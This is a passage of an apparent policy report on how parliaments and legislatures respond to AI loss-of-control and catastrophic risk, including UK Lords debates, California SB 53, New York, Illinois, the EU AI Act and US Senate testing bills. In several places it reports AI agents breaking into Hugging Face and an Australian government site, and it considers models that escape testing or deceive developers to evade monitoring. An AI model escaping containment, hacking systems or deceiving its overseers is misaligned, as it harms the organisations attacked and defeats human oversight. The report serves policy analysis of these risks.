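The usual reply is that the probabilities in this debate are not tiny. Strasburger's comparison with the nuclear industry illustrates this, although he gave no period for his 1%. Britain's nuclear regulator expects the total chance of an accident that kills 100 or more people to be below one in 100,000 a year at any site. A 1% risk over ten years is about one in 1,000 a year, which is a hundred times higher, and the event would kill everyone. However, nuclear engineers calculate their figure from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, while the AI figure is somebody's judgement. As the surveys show, a different question might have produced a very different figure.

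The reply answers anyone who says that a 5% risk is too small to matter, but not someone who suspects that the real figure is one in a million and that the 5% came from the way people think about frightening questions.

A legislator who gives enormous weight to one unlikely disaster should also consider the unlikely disasters that could follow from trying to prevent it. A ban might prevent the invention of an AI system that would have stopped a terrible pandemic. A government that could monitor all advanced computing might one day use that power to make a dictatorship permanent. These risks may not cancel out, but with risks on both sides, multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss does not settle which policy is better.

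The multiplication also requires more precision than any of the evidence can provide. When British officials appraise road schemes, they value preventing a death at roughly £2 million. At that rate, the lives of the country's whole population are worth about £140 trillion, and a £1 billion programme would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by one in 140,000. Legislators could not tell from any survey, test or incident whether a bill would reduce the risk by that much or increase it by the same amount.

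## What governments and parliaments have acknowledged

A government can say that superintelligence is possible without doing anything about it. It can also pay scientists to study the danger, put it on an official list of security threats, or change the law because of it. By December 2026 the British government had studied the danger extensively and given it limited recognition in official lists of threats, and a small change in the law was before Parliament. The European Union had changed its law without calling the danger a matter of national security.

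### Peers' questions in early 2026

MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall on 10 December 2025, and the House of Lords then discussed superintelligence four times in less than a month.

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, led the first debate, on 8 January, about MI5's warning on AI systems that might evade human control. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), he wanted the government to say publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, prevent its development in Britain, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it. He feared there might be only about five years to act.

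Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, argued that AI would escape control because people had designed systems in which nobody was responsible and nobody could intervene in time. Her argument should persuade even people who doubt that superintelligence is coming. The Ministry of Defence had just awarded the American company Palantir a £240 million contract to support critical operational decisions, and she saw a pattern of the state relying on systems it could neither inspect nor stop using. Fairfax's prohibition would not address this passive form of loss of control.

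Baroness Bennett, of the Green Party, was the main sceptic. She said there was a lot of hype about human-level AI, and that growing numbers of experts doubted language models would ever reach it. She worried more about relying on AI that stops working when the power fails, as it had for 45,000 households in Berlin that week. Even if she is right about human-level AI, that does not rule out loss of control, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face six months later did not need to match people at everything.

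Replying for the government, Lord Leong said that advanced AI had become relevant to national security, that AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models, and that ministers were preparing for possible rapid progress. He did not answer any of Fairfax's three demands. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, interrupted to ask whether regulating the users of AI gave its developers a free pass. Leong said the government was still working out at which level to regulate, and added that he personally thought it would be very difficult to cover everything in one AI bill. That is a fair objection to a comprehensive bill, but it does not apply to a law covering only the few most powerful systems.

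On 26 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, raised the subject at question time. Clement-Jones pointed out that Labour had promised binding regulation in its manifesto and, 18 months into government, had not even published a consultation. According to the record on Westminster Brief, the minister answered that existing regulators were already acting and that the government does not speculate about future legislation.

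Baroness Harding, a Conservative, suggested a commission modelled on the Warnock committee, which the government set up in 1982 to consider the ethics of human embryology. The committee proposed a 14-day limit on research using human embryos at a time when scientists could keep them alive for only a couple of days. Parliament put the limit into law in 1990, and it still applies. This is a good precedent for deciding what to forbid before anyone can do it, but scientists have no measure of how close an AI system is to superintelligence that is comparable to counting days. The minister replied that AISI publishes its findings for everyone to consider, but did not answer Harding's question about ethics.

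### The moratorium debate

Hunt returned on 29 January to ask whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. This debate, also published on Parallel Parliament (2026), was the fullest of the four exchanges. Hunt argued that no country, including the United States and China, had an interest in losing control of its armed forces or infrastructure. He reminded peers that rival states had agreed a nuclear treaty in the 1980s and a ban on chemical weapons in the 1990s.

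Clement-Jones also cited the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, and incorrectly told the House that every country had signed it within two years. About two dozen countries signed at the start, and not until 2009 had every state ratified it. The protocol is still one of the most successful treaties ever made, but its membership grew over two decades. A moratorium on superintelligence would have to include the leading AI powers from the beginning.

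Lord Markham, a Conservative, gave the best speech against a moratorium. He said regulation works only if everyone follows it. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium and huge facilities that other countries can observe, and North Korea still acquired them. He thought superintelligence would take fewer resources and be easier to hide, so a moratorium would restrict the West while North Korea or al-Qaeda kept developing it. He preferred to spend heavily on checking models and on research into kill switches, which Britain could then offer to everybody.

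Markham makes a strong argument against one country stopping alone, but Hunt had asked for an international agreement. The argument also depends on superintelligence being cheap to build, but for now a terrorist group could not easily obtain or hide the chips and electricity required. If better methods reduce those needs enough, Markham will be right that nobody could enforce a moratorium.

Several peers proposed measures short of a moratorium. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable, but asked the government to consult on giving AISI a statutory basis and requiring companies to let it test their models. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative and former security minister, said a moratorium would be highly desirable but was impossible in the short term while Donald Trump was president. She wanted to require researchers to tell the government what they were working on. These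 proposals would change the law without prohibiting anything, and a legislator could support them without deciding how likely extinction is.

Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, asked the minister to formally acknowledge the extinction risk as a national security priority. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government, did not do so, and did not say whether the government would seek a moratorium. She said that AISI shares its evidence on the most serious risks with the Home Office and the National Cyber Security Centre. She also argued that being competitive in AI would keep Britain "safest of all", because it matters who builds and influences the models. However, Leong had told peers three weeks earlier that American companies are the main providers of frontier models, so Britain's influence depends largely on persuading foreign companies.

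On 3 February another minister told the Lords that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, which would significantly affect the economy and national security. The peer who had asked the question thanked him for indicating that superintelligence was expected within the next couple of years, which the minister had not said. The record on Westminster Brief (2026) also includes a sceptical peer who said most experts expected machines to match human intelligence between 2040 and 2045, if at all, and who wanted more government contracts for small British AI firms.

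The minister promised to "legislate where necessary" without stifling innovation. He also said AISI tests models against clear red lines, including self-replication and deception. AISI can't impose consequences for crossing these lines because it can only advise. If it found that a new model could copy itself onto other computers, the developer could still release the model.

### Written answers

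Ministers' written answers are a better guide to what the government is willing to say than their replies in debate, where they can avoid a question by running out of time.

In November 2025 an MP asked how the government was monitoring superintelligence. According to Parallel Parliament, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, replied on 3 December that the development of superintelligence was a possibility to take seriously and that AISI's role was to build up evidence, including on loss of control. The answer indicates that the government is studying the danger, but it doesn't announce any decision about what to do with the evidence.

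Two questions from February 2026 asked for specifics about loss of control. One asked how the technology department defines the term and whether other departments share the definition. Narayan's reply of 5 March, published on Parallel Parliament, does not contain a definition. The other asked what mechanisms coordinate the government's preparations for loss of control. Narayan repeated the first answer word for word and named no mechanism.

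The answer says the government will legislate where the evidence reveals serious gaps. It also says up to £27 million is available for research into keeping AI systems under control, compared with the £15 million ministers mentioned in January. It attributes concern about loss of control to "many experts", which is more cautious than ministers' wording about superintelligence in November, though the difference may only reflect a civil servant's choice of words.

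The missing definition is more important. Suppose the Home Office counts a system as out of control only if it resists being shut down, while the technology department includes any agent that goes beyond its instructions. They would disagree about whether the Hugging Face break-in qualified, and so about which department was responsible for dealing with it.

### The ControlAI campaign

ControlAI, the group that drafted Alex Sobel's ban bill, helped with many of the speeches in the Lords. Fairfax said it had helped him prepare his, Hunt and Foster thanked it for its support, and Baroness Ritchie acknowledged a briefing from its advisers. Some speakers also used the same evidence. Lord Goldsmith on 8 January and Clement-Jones on 29 January both cited the admission by Anthropic's chief executive that people understand perhaps 3% of how AI systems work. Hunt and Foster mentioned that Demis Hassabis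 of Google DeepMind would support a pause if every other company and country joined.

The speeches are not a dozen independent assessments of the risk, though there is nothing improper in legislators using briefings. Campaigners and trade bodies brief them on most subjects, and Baroness Browning quoted a briefing from an engineering institution in the same debate as Fairfax.

ControlAI has also asked parliamentarians to sign a statement. Clement-Jones reported more than 100 supporters in January 2026, and Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, reported more than 125 by the end of July. The supporters come from several parties and make up fewer than one in ten members of the two Houses.

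Accounts differ on what the parliamentarians support. Ahmed describes a campaign for the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. Goldsmith said the parliamentarians had called for superintelligence to be prohibited until people know how to control it. Clement-Jones listed a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, a prohibition on dangerous capabilities, safety demonstrations before deployment, and licences for advanced AI. The statement ControlAI first circulated was milder than most of these demands. It described superintelligent systems as a danger to national and global security and called for the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI.

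A legislator who signed that statement has therefore not necessarily endorsed a ban. When campaigners asked Burnham for one in September, just over 70 parliamentarians supported the request. Some signatories who did not support it may not have been asked, but others probably want the risk recognised and regulated without a ban.

Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that success would mean formal recognition with guardrails, as well as serious investment in British AI. These aims could conflict, because British companies given public money to catch up with American ones would have a strong interest in opposing limits on the most advanced systems.

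In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI bill on human rights grounds. AI already affects people's rights, for instance when an employer uses it to choose between job applicants, so ministers could accept the recommendation without taking a view on superintelligence.

### The government's position after the break-ins

Ministers became much more direct after the summer's incidents. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement on 7 September, Narayan (2026) warned that if AI capabilities advanced faster than the techniques for controlling them, this could pose "a significant risk to public safety and national security". He was now stating the government's own view, though still conditionally.

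He also listed AISI, the institute Britain relies on to study loss of control, among the organisations whose agents had done things their operators did not intend. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. After detecting the incident, a minor case of loss of control, it stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results.

Narayan thought that existing good practice, together with comprehensive monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. This is reassuring about the technology, but it also suggests a gap in the law, because the good practice is only advice and developers are free to ignore it. He added that the organisations the agents broke into had all met their countries' cyber security standards. Tighter rules for hospitals and power companies would therefore not be enough, because the main failure was in how the developers contained their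 agents.

The government committed £115 million from the Defence Investment Plan to two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and the other to build a team that can respond to incidents involving AI agents. The use of defence funding suggests that ministers regard the subject as a security matter.

In October the minister, by then attending cabinet, compared AI with the Industrial Revolution. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that Parliament's laws to protect children in factories achieved little until it created an inspectorate in 1833. He concluded that institutions with expertise matter as much as laws. AISI has more than a hundred technical experts, far more than the inspectorate's original four inspectors, but it has no legal power equivalent to their right to enter the mills.

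An OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government website earlier in the year, and Narayan said it seemed "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain's defences would be breached (as quoted in LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*).

The strongest official warning so far came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), in a letter to Burnham dated 29 November that the government published the next day. The letter describes companies using AI to build their next models and discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement (AI Security Institute, 2026). Burnham said this prospect had come a lot closer in recent months. His tentative warning to MPs that AI could outpace human oversight also came from the letter. The institute wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would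 be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

AISI was admitting ignorance. Supporters of a ban will say that nobody should build systems that nobody knows how to control. Opponents can answer that a lack of evidence is a reason to do more research, and that control techniques may improve along with the systems. The letter supports either a ban or more research more strongly than it supports carrying on as before.

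Burnham responded by creating a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at a summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street lists four aims for the agreement.

- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers should be open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
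- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks.
- AI should benefit the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these bans building superintelligence, although a strict reading of the first might rule out a system that nobody could stop. G20 agreements are political promises that courts can't enforce, and the group includes the United States, whose president opposes international guardrails. Burnham himself acknowledged that the world could not wait for the summit.

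Burnham's plan also took shape quickly. Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked which aspects of AI security Britain would prioritise at the G20. A Foreign Office minister replied on 27 November, in a written answer on the UK Parliament website, that details would follow the Miami summit. Burnham announced his four aims three days later.

He discussed them alongside a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he said had been carried out with AI tools. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Investigators had not identified the attacker. If a person or a state used AI to carry out the attack, it was an ordinary security threat. It would then be a good reason to improve defences, but little evidence about whether AI systems will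 escape human control.

### Other governments and the United Nations

Few parliaments have given superintelligence as much attention as Westminster. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, a worldwide organisation of parliaments, covers 68 countries in *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), which it updates every month. The entries for Argentina, Belgium, Chile, Colombia and Cyprus all include bills or laws against deepfakes, faked images and recordings that AI makes easy to produce. Deepfakes already harm people, and legislators can define the offence precisely.

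The European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. The recitals, which explain the Act's purposes, mention unintended problems of control among the risks from the most capable general-purpose models, and the Act requires developers to assess and reduce such risks. But it treats AI mainly as a product and leaves national security to the member states. The EU therefore already has binding duties that British peers are still asking for. This is good evidence that a legislature can regulate AI without first declaring a security threat.

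The Council of Europe, a separate organisation that includes Britain, has a convention on AI, human rights and democracy. The convention likewise does not require states to apply it to their national security activities. In February a peer asked when Britain would ratify it, and the minister gave no date.

After the OpenAI agent's intrusion in Australia, the government said it knew of no access to personal medical records and had no evidence of a wider compromise. The Senate's main AI inquiry had reported much earlier, in November 2024, and recommended legislation on high-risk uses of AI, along with measures on workers' rights and the environmental effects of data centres. A law on high-risk uses might not have covered the intrusion, because nobody was using the agent to target the Australian government.

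In Canada, a House of Commons committee began studying the challenges of AI and its regulation in the second half of 2025. In February 2026 it questioned the minister for AI about the national strategy and future rules. An earlier government bill would have created criminal penalties for reckless uses of AI, but it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

China's official statements go further in acknowledging these risks than many Western legislators assume. In 2023 it signed the Bletchley declaration, which refers to problems of control. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned that future AI might acquire resources, replicate itself and try to seize control from humans. This is close to what Sobel and Fairfax fear. Yet when China's legislature and its main advisory body met in March 2025, the premier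 presented AI as a key sector for national innovation, and the concerns raised were mostly about misuse such as deepfakes. China's leaders may believe the framework's warnings and still want to build advanced AI quickly, as many American officials do.

UN institutions have mainly studied and discussed the subject. The General Assembly has set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. More than 300 prominent people used the Assembly's 2025 meeting to launch a call for international "red lines", including a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. The Assembly did not adopt the call, and it binds no government, although campaigners sometimes present it as a UN initiative.

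The Security Council can impose obligations on every state, including economic sanctions. It held a briefing on AI in September 2026, which created no obligations. The United States and China can each veto a binding resolution, so the Council is unlikely to impose a ban, though it is a useful place to issue a warning.

| | Furthest step on loss of control | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Included in a departmental risk register; response team funded; clause on AI incidents pending | Compulsory testing of models; a separate entry in the National Risk Register |
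| European Union | Binding duties on developers of the riskiest models | A common security policy, since member states keep national security |
| United States | Laws that require studies of existential risk and of military AGI | Federal duties on private developers |
| China | Official framework that describes the risk | A public commitment to limit development |
| Australia | Inquiry into AI in general | A law on frontier models |
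| Canada | Committee study | A replacement for the lapsed bill |
| United Nations | Scientific panel and dialogue | Any binding decision |

### What formal recognition would change

Berger and Foster want the British government to formally recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. Recognition alone would give ministers no new powers, so AISI still could not enter a laboratory or require a company to hand over a model.

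Prime ministers have already made statements close to the one Fairfax wanted. In October 2023 Rishi Sunak said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could lose control of AI completely. He then hosted the Bletchley summit and set up AISI, but he did not propose a law. Recognising the risk led to research and diplomacy, both of which depended on companies' cooperation.

A separate entry in the government's classified risk assessment would be more useful than another speech, because officials would have to estimate how likely an incident is and decide who would call the developer, who could disconnect a data centre, and how people would buy food if card payments failed for a week. The two unanswered questions from February were about this kind of preparation.

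Burnham's committee and the new response team now provide some of what formal recognition would, so recognition would add less than it would have done in January. It would still make the preparations harder for a later government to abandon. Select committees could also ask each year whether the official estimate had changed, and why ministers had not sought powers to match it.

The wording would matter because emergency planners can prepare for "loss of control of AI agents" but can do little about "extinction from superintelligence". Listing loss of control would probably save more lives in the next few years, even if extinction is the greater danger.

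### Why ministers have held back

Ministers most often cite uncertainty as their reason for not legislating. They do not know whether or when superintelligence will arrive, and they want evidence of serious gaps before they act. This position was reasonable in early 2026 but is weaker now, because the government's own advisers have said there is no reliable evidence that safety techniques will work on much more capable systems. It is still a good argument against an immediate ban, but it does not explain why testing is still voluntary.

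Ministers also believe that most AI should be regulated at the point of use, by regulators who already understand fields such as medicine or finance. This works well for a hospital's diagnostic software, but not for an agent that escapes during training, before it has any users.

Britain also wants American companies to keep investing there, and Lloyd and Leong both ended their speeches with investment, data centres and skills. It needs access to those companies' models too, which AISI tests by agreement. LBC reports that the White House had stopped Britain from using the latest American models until Narayan lobbied to restore access. No minister has cited fear of losing access again as a reason to avoid legislation, but ministers have very likely considered it. If a law compelled companies to submit models, they could respond by keeping their newest systems out of Britain, which could leave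 AISI with fewer models to test despite its greater authority.

Narayan has said that Britain will go further than its allies where it must to protect the public. He has also warned that no country can isolate itself, because developers openly distribute increasingly capable models. Even if both points are true, a British law could set conditions for companies that want to sell to British customers or run data centres in Britain, which would give Britain some influence over foreign developers without a treaty.

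Parliamentary custom explains some of the government's silence. Ministers rarely announce a bill before the King's Speech, so peers can infer little about the government's plans from a refusal to speculate. But Labour promised binding rules in 2024, and custom has never prevented a minister from publishing a consultation.

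## Catastrophic risk as a legal threshold

A legislature can name an amount of harm, such as a number of deaths, and impose duties on companies whose AI models might cause that much. It doesn't have to decide how likely human extinction is to do this. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws. The European Union uses a broader test with no number. Two bills in the US Congress proposed having the government test models for particular dangers or design the tests.

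### California's definition

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. In their opening findings, legislators wrote of "concern" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but they did not mention extinction.

The Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. An accident that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would meet the casualty threshold. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must cause it in one of three ways.

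1. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Without meaningful human supervision, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

Evading control therefore counts, but only when it could lead to harm on that scale. The second item also leaves a gap. If a criminal gang directed a model step by step through a cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage, the attack would fall outside the list because people were supervising the model throughout. Ordinary computer crime law covers the gang, but it does not require the developer to consider the danger beforehand.

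The Act also excludes risk from information already available elsewhere in much the same form, and harm from a combination of programs if the developer's model did not materially contribute to that harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage, which is sensible because bad publicity can reduce a large company's market value by a billion dollars in a morning. The Act also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". If the armed forces lawfully deployed a model and lost control of it, the resulting deaths might fall outside the definition, although this is one of the cases that worry national security experts most.

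### What the threshold triggers

SB 53 applies to companies that train models above a compute threshold and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue over $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

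The Act does not forbid a company to release a model that poses a catastrophic risk. A developer could comply by writing a weak framework and following it. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on media reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Act does make tips more likely, because it bars retaliation against employees who work on these risks. But a $1 million penalty is small for a company with revenue in the tens of billions, so bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent.

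### New York and Illinois

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as New York's legislature originally passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill defined this as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. This version was stricter than California's law, despite its higher casualty threshold, because of the ban on release.

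Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She approved it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, according to Davis Polk. The amended Act, which she signed on 27 March 2026, no longer contains the prohibition. It is closer to California's law, including in some key definitions (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Like California, New York deals separately with loss of equity, in a section listed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

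Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, five days before OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face. The act copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, with the same casualty and damage figures, causes and exclusions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common model emerging among the three states.

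Illinois's main addition is a yearly independent audit starting in 2028, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the first such requirement in the country. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and its payment cannot depend on the result. This partly answers the complaint about enforcement, since an outsider would read the unredacted documents. But the auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, and a developer can do both and still have a dangerous model.

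New York's law and most of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, so in early December 2026 only California's was in force.

### Catastrophic and existential risk in statutes

American law now uses "catastrophic" for harm on two very different scales. The federal Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 applies the word to events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and treats existential risk as a separate category. Under the state laws, an event can count as catastrophic if it does about as much harm as a serious train crash.

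The state laws have no category above catastrophic risk. A developer would have the same duties and face the same fines whether its model might injure 60 people or kill everyone. SB 53 is therefore not official recognition that AI could cause extinction.

The low threshold has advantages. A legislator who thinks talk of extinction is absurd can still vote for a bill that uses it, and a court can count injuries more easily than it can judge whether civilisation was in danger. A developer looking for ways its model could kill more than 50 people will also examine some of the abilities that would matter in a much larger disaster, such as evading control or helping to design a virus.

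Permanence makes a catastrophe existential, but the number of casualties does not measure whether people could recover. A legislature could cover existential risk by adding a second test, with stricter duties, for harm that may be irreversible, but none of the three states has done so.

### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through products and services that use the model. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths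 or amount of damage, and it does not require the harm to come from a single incident.

A developer could hardly tell from such general wording what to test for. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies that sign it must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code describes the last as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists deception, self-replication and power-seeking among the possible sources. This is broader than the third item on California's list because the Code sets no minimum number of potential casualties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that does not sign must show another way that it meets its duties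 under the Act.

The EU had little choice but to regulate AI mainly through market law, because it can legislate only where its treaties allow. The AI Act relies chiefly on a treaty article that permits common rules for the single market, while another article makes national security the "sole responsibility of each Member State". The Act therefore does not cover AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if such a system escaped its operators' control.

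Market law gives the EU power over foreign companies, because an American developer that wants European customers has to comply. The Commission can restrict or recall a model, and it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, which supporters of a ban see as a weakness of all product law. The Code partly addresses this by asking signatories to assess risks during development too, but a developer could still build a dangerous model for its own use and never offer it in Europe.

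### The federal testing bills

Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act in December 2024. The bill would have used tests to decide which models were too dangerous to release. Senator Maggie Hassan's office, in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, describes it as dealing "exclusively" with threats to US national security. The bill covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats.

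The U.S. Congress bill *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, with a four-step process.

1. The office would design an evaluation and set a baseline, meaning how capable a person would be of creating one of these threats without a frontier model.
2. The developer would run the evaluation before release and send in the results.
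3. The office could then take up to 90 days to review the model and ask for more material.
4. If the developer had not done enough to reduce the risk, the head of the office could forbid the release. Anyone who knowingly released the model anyway could go to prison for up to ten years.

For misuse, the baseline is a better measure than a number of deaths because it isolates what the model adds. If a chemistry student could already make the poison from library books, a model that explains how has added little. But the comparison does not work for loss of control, since without the model nothing could escape. The bill did not try to cover loss of control, and it prohibited the office from requiring evaluations for anything beyond the five threats. MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* greatly overstates the bill's purpose, since the text never uses the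 word "existential". The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a broader bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on the day Newsom signed SB 53. It would require developers of models above a compute threshold to take part in an Energy Department testing programme and to hand over their code, training data and model weights on request. A company that released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

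The programme would estimate the likelihood of an "adverse AI incident", which covers loss of control, deception of a system's operators, threats to critical infrastructure and weaponisation by an adversary, with no minimum level of harm. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system breaks its operators' rules or operates "beyond the scope intended". Read literally, this includes a shop's chatbot offering a discount it was supposed to refuse. Such a broad definition is less of a problem in a testing programme than it would be in a duty to report every incident, but officials would still have to separate trivial cases from dangerous ones.

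Unlike the state laws, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill explicitly covers existential risk. Its programme would help Congress determine whether AI could "pose existential threats to humanity", and would propose options, including nationalisation, if superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The bill does not define "existential" and relies on testing to determine whether such a threat exists, although test results do not translate into a probability of extinction.

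The 2024 bill would have tested for fewer dangers than the 2025 bill, but it would have let officials refuse a release. Under the 2025 bill, a developer that took part in the testing programme could release a model even if it had done badly. Someone worried about loss of control would want the 2025 bill's tests and the power to refuse a release. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* records no progress on the 2025 bill since the Senate referred it to its commerce committee on the day of introduction. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

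A third proposal came from Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar and two Republicans, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune. In a September 2026 social media post quoted by Semafor, Cruz described it as legislation on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on a draft, but the senators had not published it. As Cruz described it, the proposal would be even narrower than the 2024 bill and would not cover the Hugging Face break-in, because that was a cyberattack. But a social media post is weak evidence of a bill's final wording, and the sponsors may have mentioned only the parts that are easiest to agree on. Thune's support matters most until January, when the Democrats take control of the Senate.

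### Three test cases

The definitions give different results when applied to a costly cyberattack, a harmless escape and a gradual loss of human power. The table covers only measures with a published text.

| Measure | Unsupervised cyberattack costing $900 million | Model escapes a test and harms nobody | Slow disempowerment with no single incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Below the damage threshold | Usually not reportable | Not covered |
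| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Covered | Covered by the Code in some cases | Possibly covered |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | Covered as a cyber risk | Covered only if it reveals a cyber risk | Not covered |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Covered if it involves loss of control or threatens critical infrastructure | Covered | Partly covered |

The state laws' $1 billion damage threshold will exclude near misses, such as a $900 million attack, as any threshold would. A bigger problem is that it is unclear which losses count. Suppose an AI agent, acting on its own, disables a payments company. The laws count damage to property, including intangible property such as data, but it is unclear whether they count the sales a shop lost while its card machines were down. One lawyer might put the damage at $300 million and another at $2 billion.

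The definition also depends on foreseeable risk rather than actual damage. If the developer could have foreseen an attack causing more than $1 billion in damage, it should have assessed that possibility, even though the actual attack caused less. And if the developer had lost control of the agent and one person was injured as a result, perhaps because a pharmacy could not dispense a prescription, the company would have to report the incident regardless of the financial damage. In 2024, California legislators passed SB 1047, which set a lower threshold of $500 million for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but Newsom vetoed it.

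The second case is a model that escapes its test environment, reaches the internet and harms nobody before engineers stop it. California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which includes loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Legislators chose this limit deliberately, and an analysis for the California State Assembly records amendments that narrowed some categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm". Illinois uses the same list of incidents, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives the same wording on loss of control for New York.

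A harmless escape could still qualify if the model deceived its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue about whether the Hugging Face break-in met these conditions. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, not trying to make them deceive their supervisors, but it is less clear that setting up an unauthorised message board counts as deception.

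The narrow wording spares officials many trivial reports, but it also deprives them of some of the best evidence they could get. Airlines report near misses because the next one may be a crash, and an escape that hurts nobody is the AI equivalent. As a partial substitute, the states require large developers to send summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months. Those assessments should cover models that get around oversight, so an escape might appear there, but weeks later and in a summary the company wrote itself. The EU Code is better in this respect because signatories must report a serious security breach in which a model copies its own weights out. It is less clear whether they would have to report an agent that reached the internet without copying out its weights.

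In the third case, banks, courts and ministries hand over more decisions to AI every year, until after two decades no one can overrule the systems or manage without them. The state laws do not cover this case. It involves no single incident, perhaps no injury, and no evasion of control, because people gave the control away. The EU's definition could cover it as harm to "society as a whole", but the duties fall on the model's developer, which may have thousands of customers and cannot see the combined effect of their decisions. Hawley and Blumenthal come closest to covering it by including "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", although they list this as a kind of incident.

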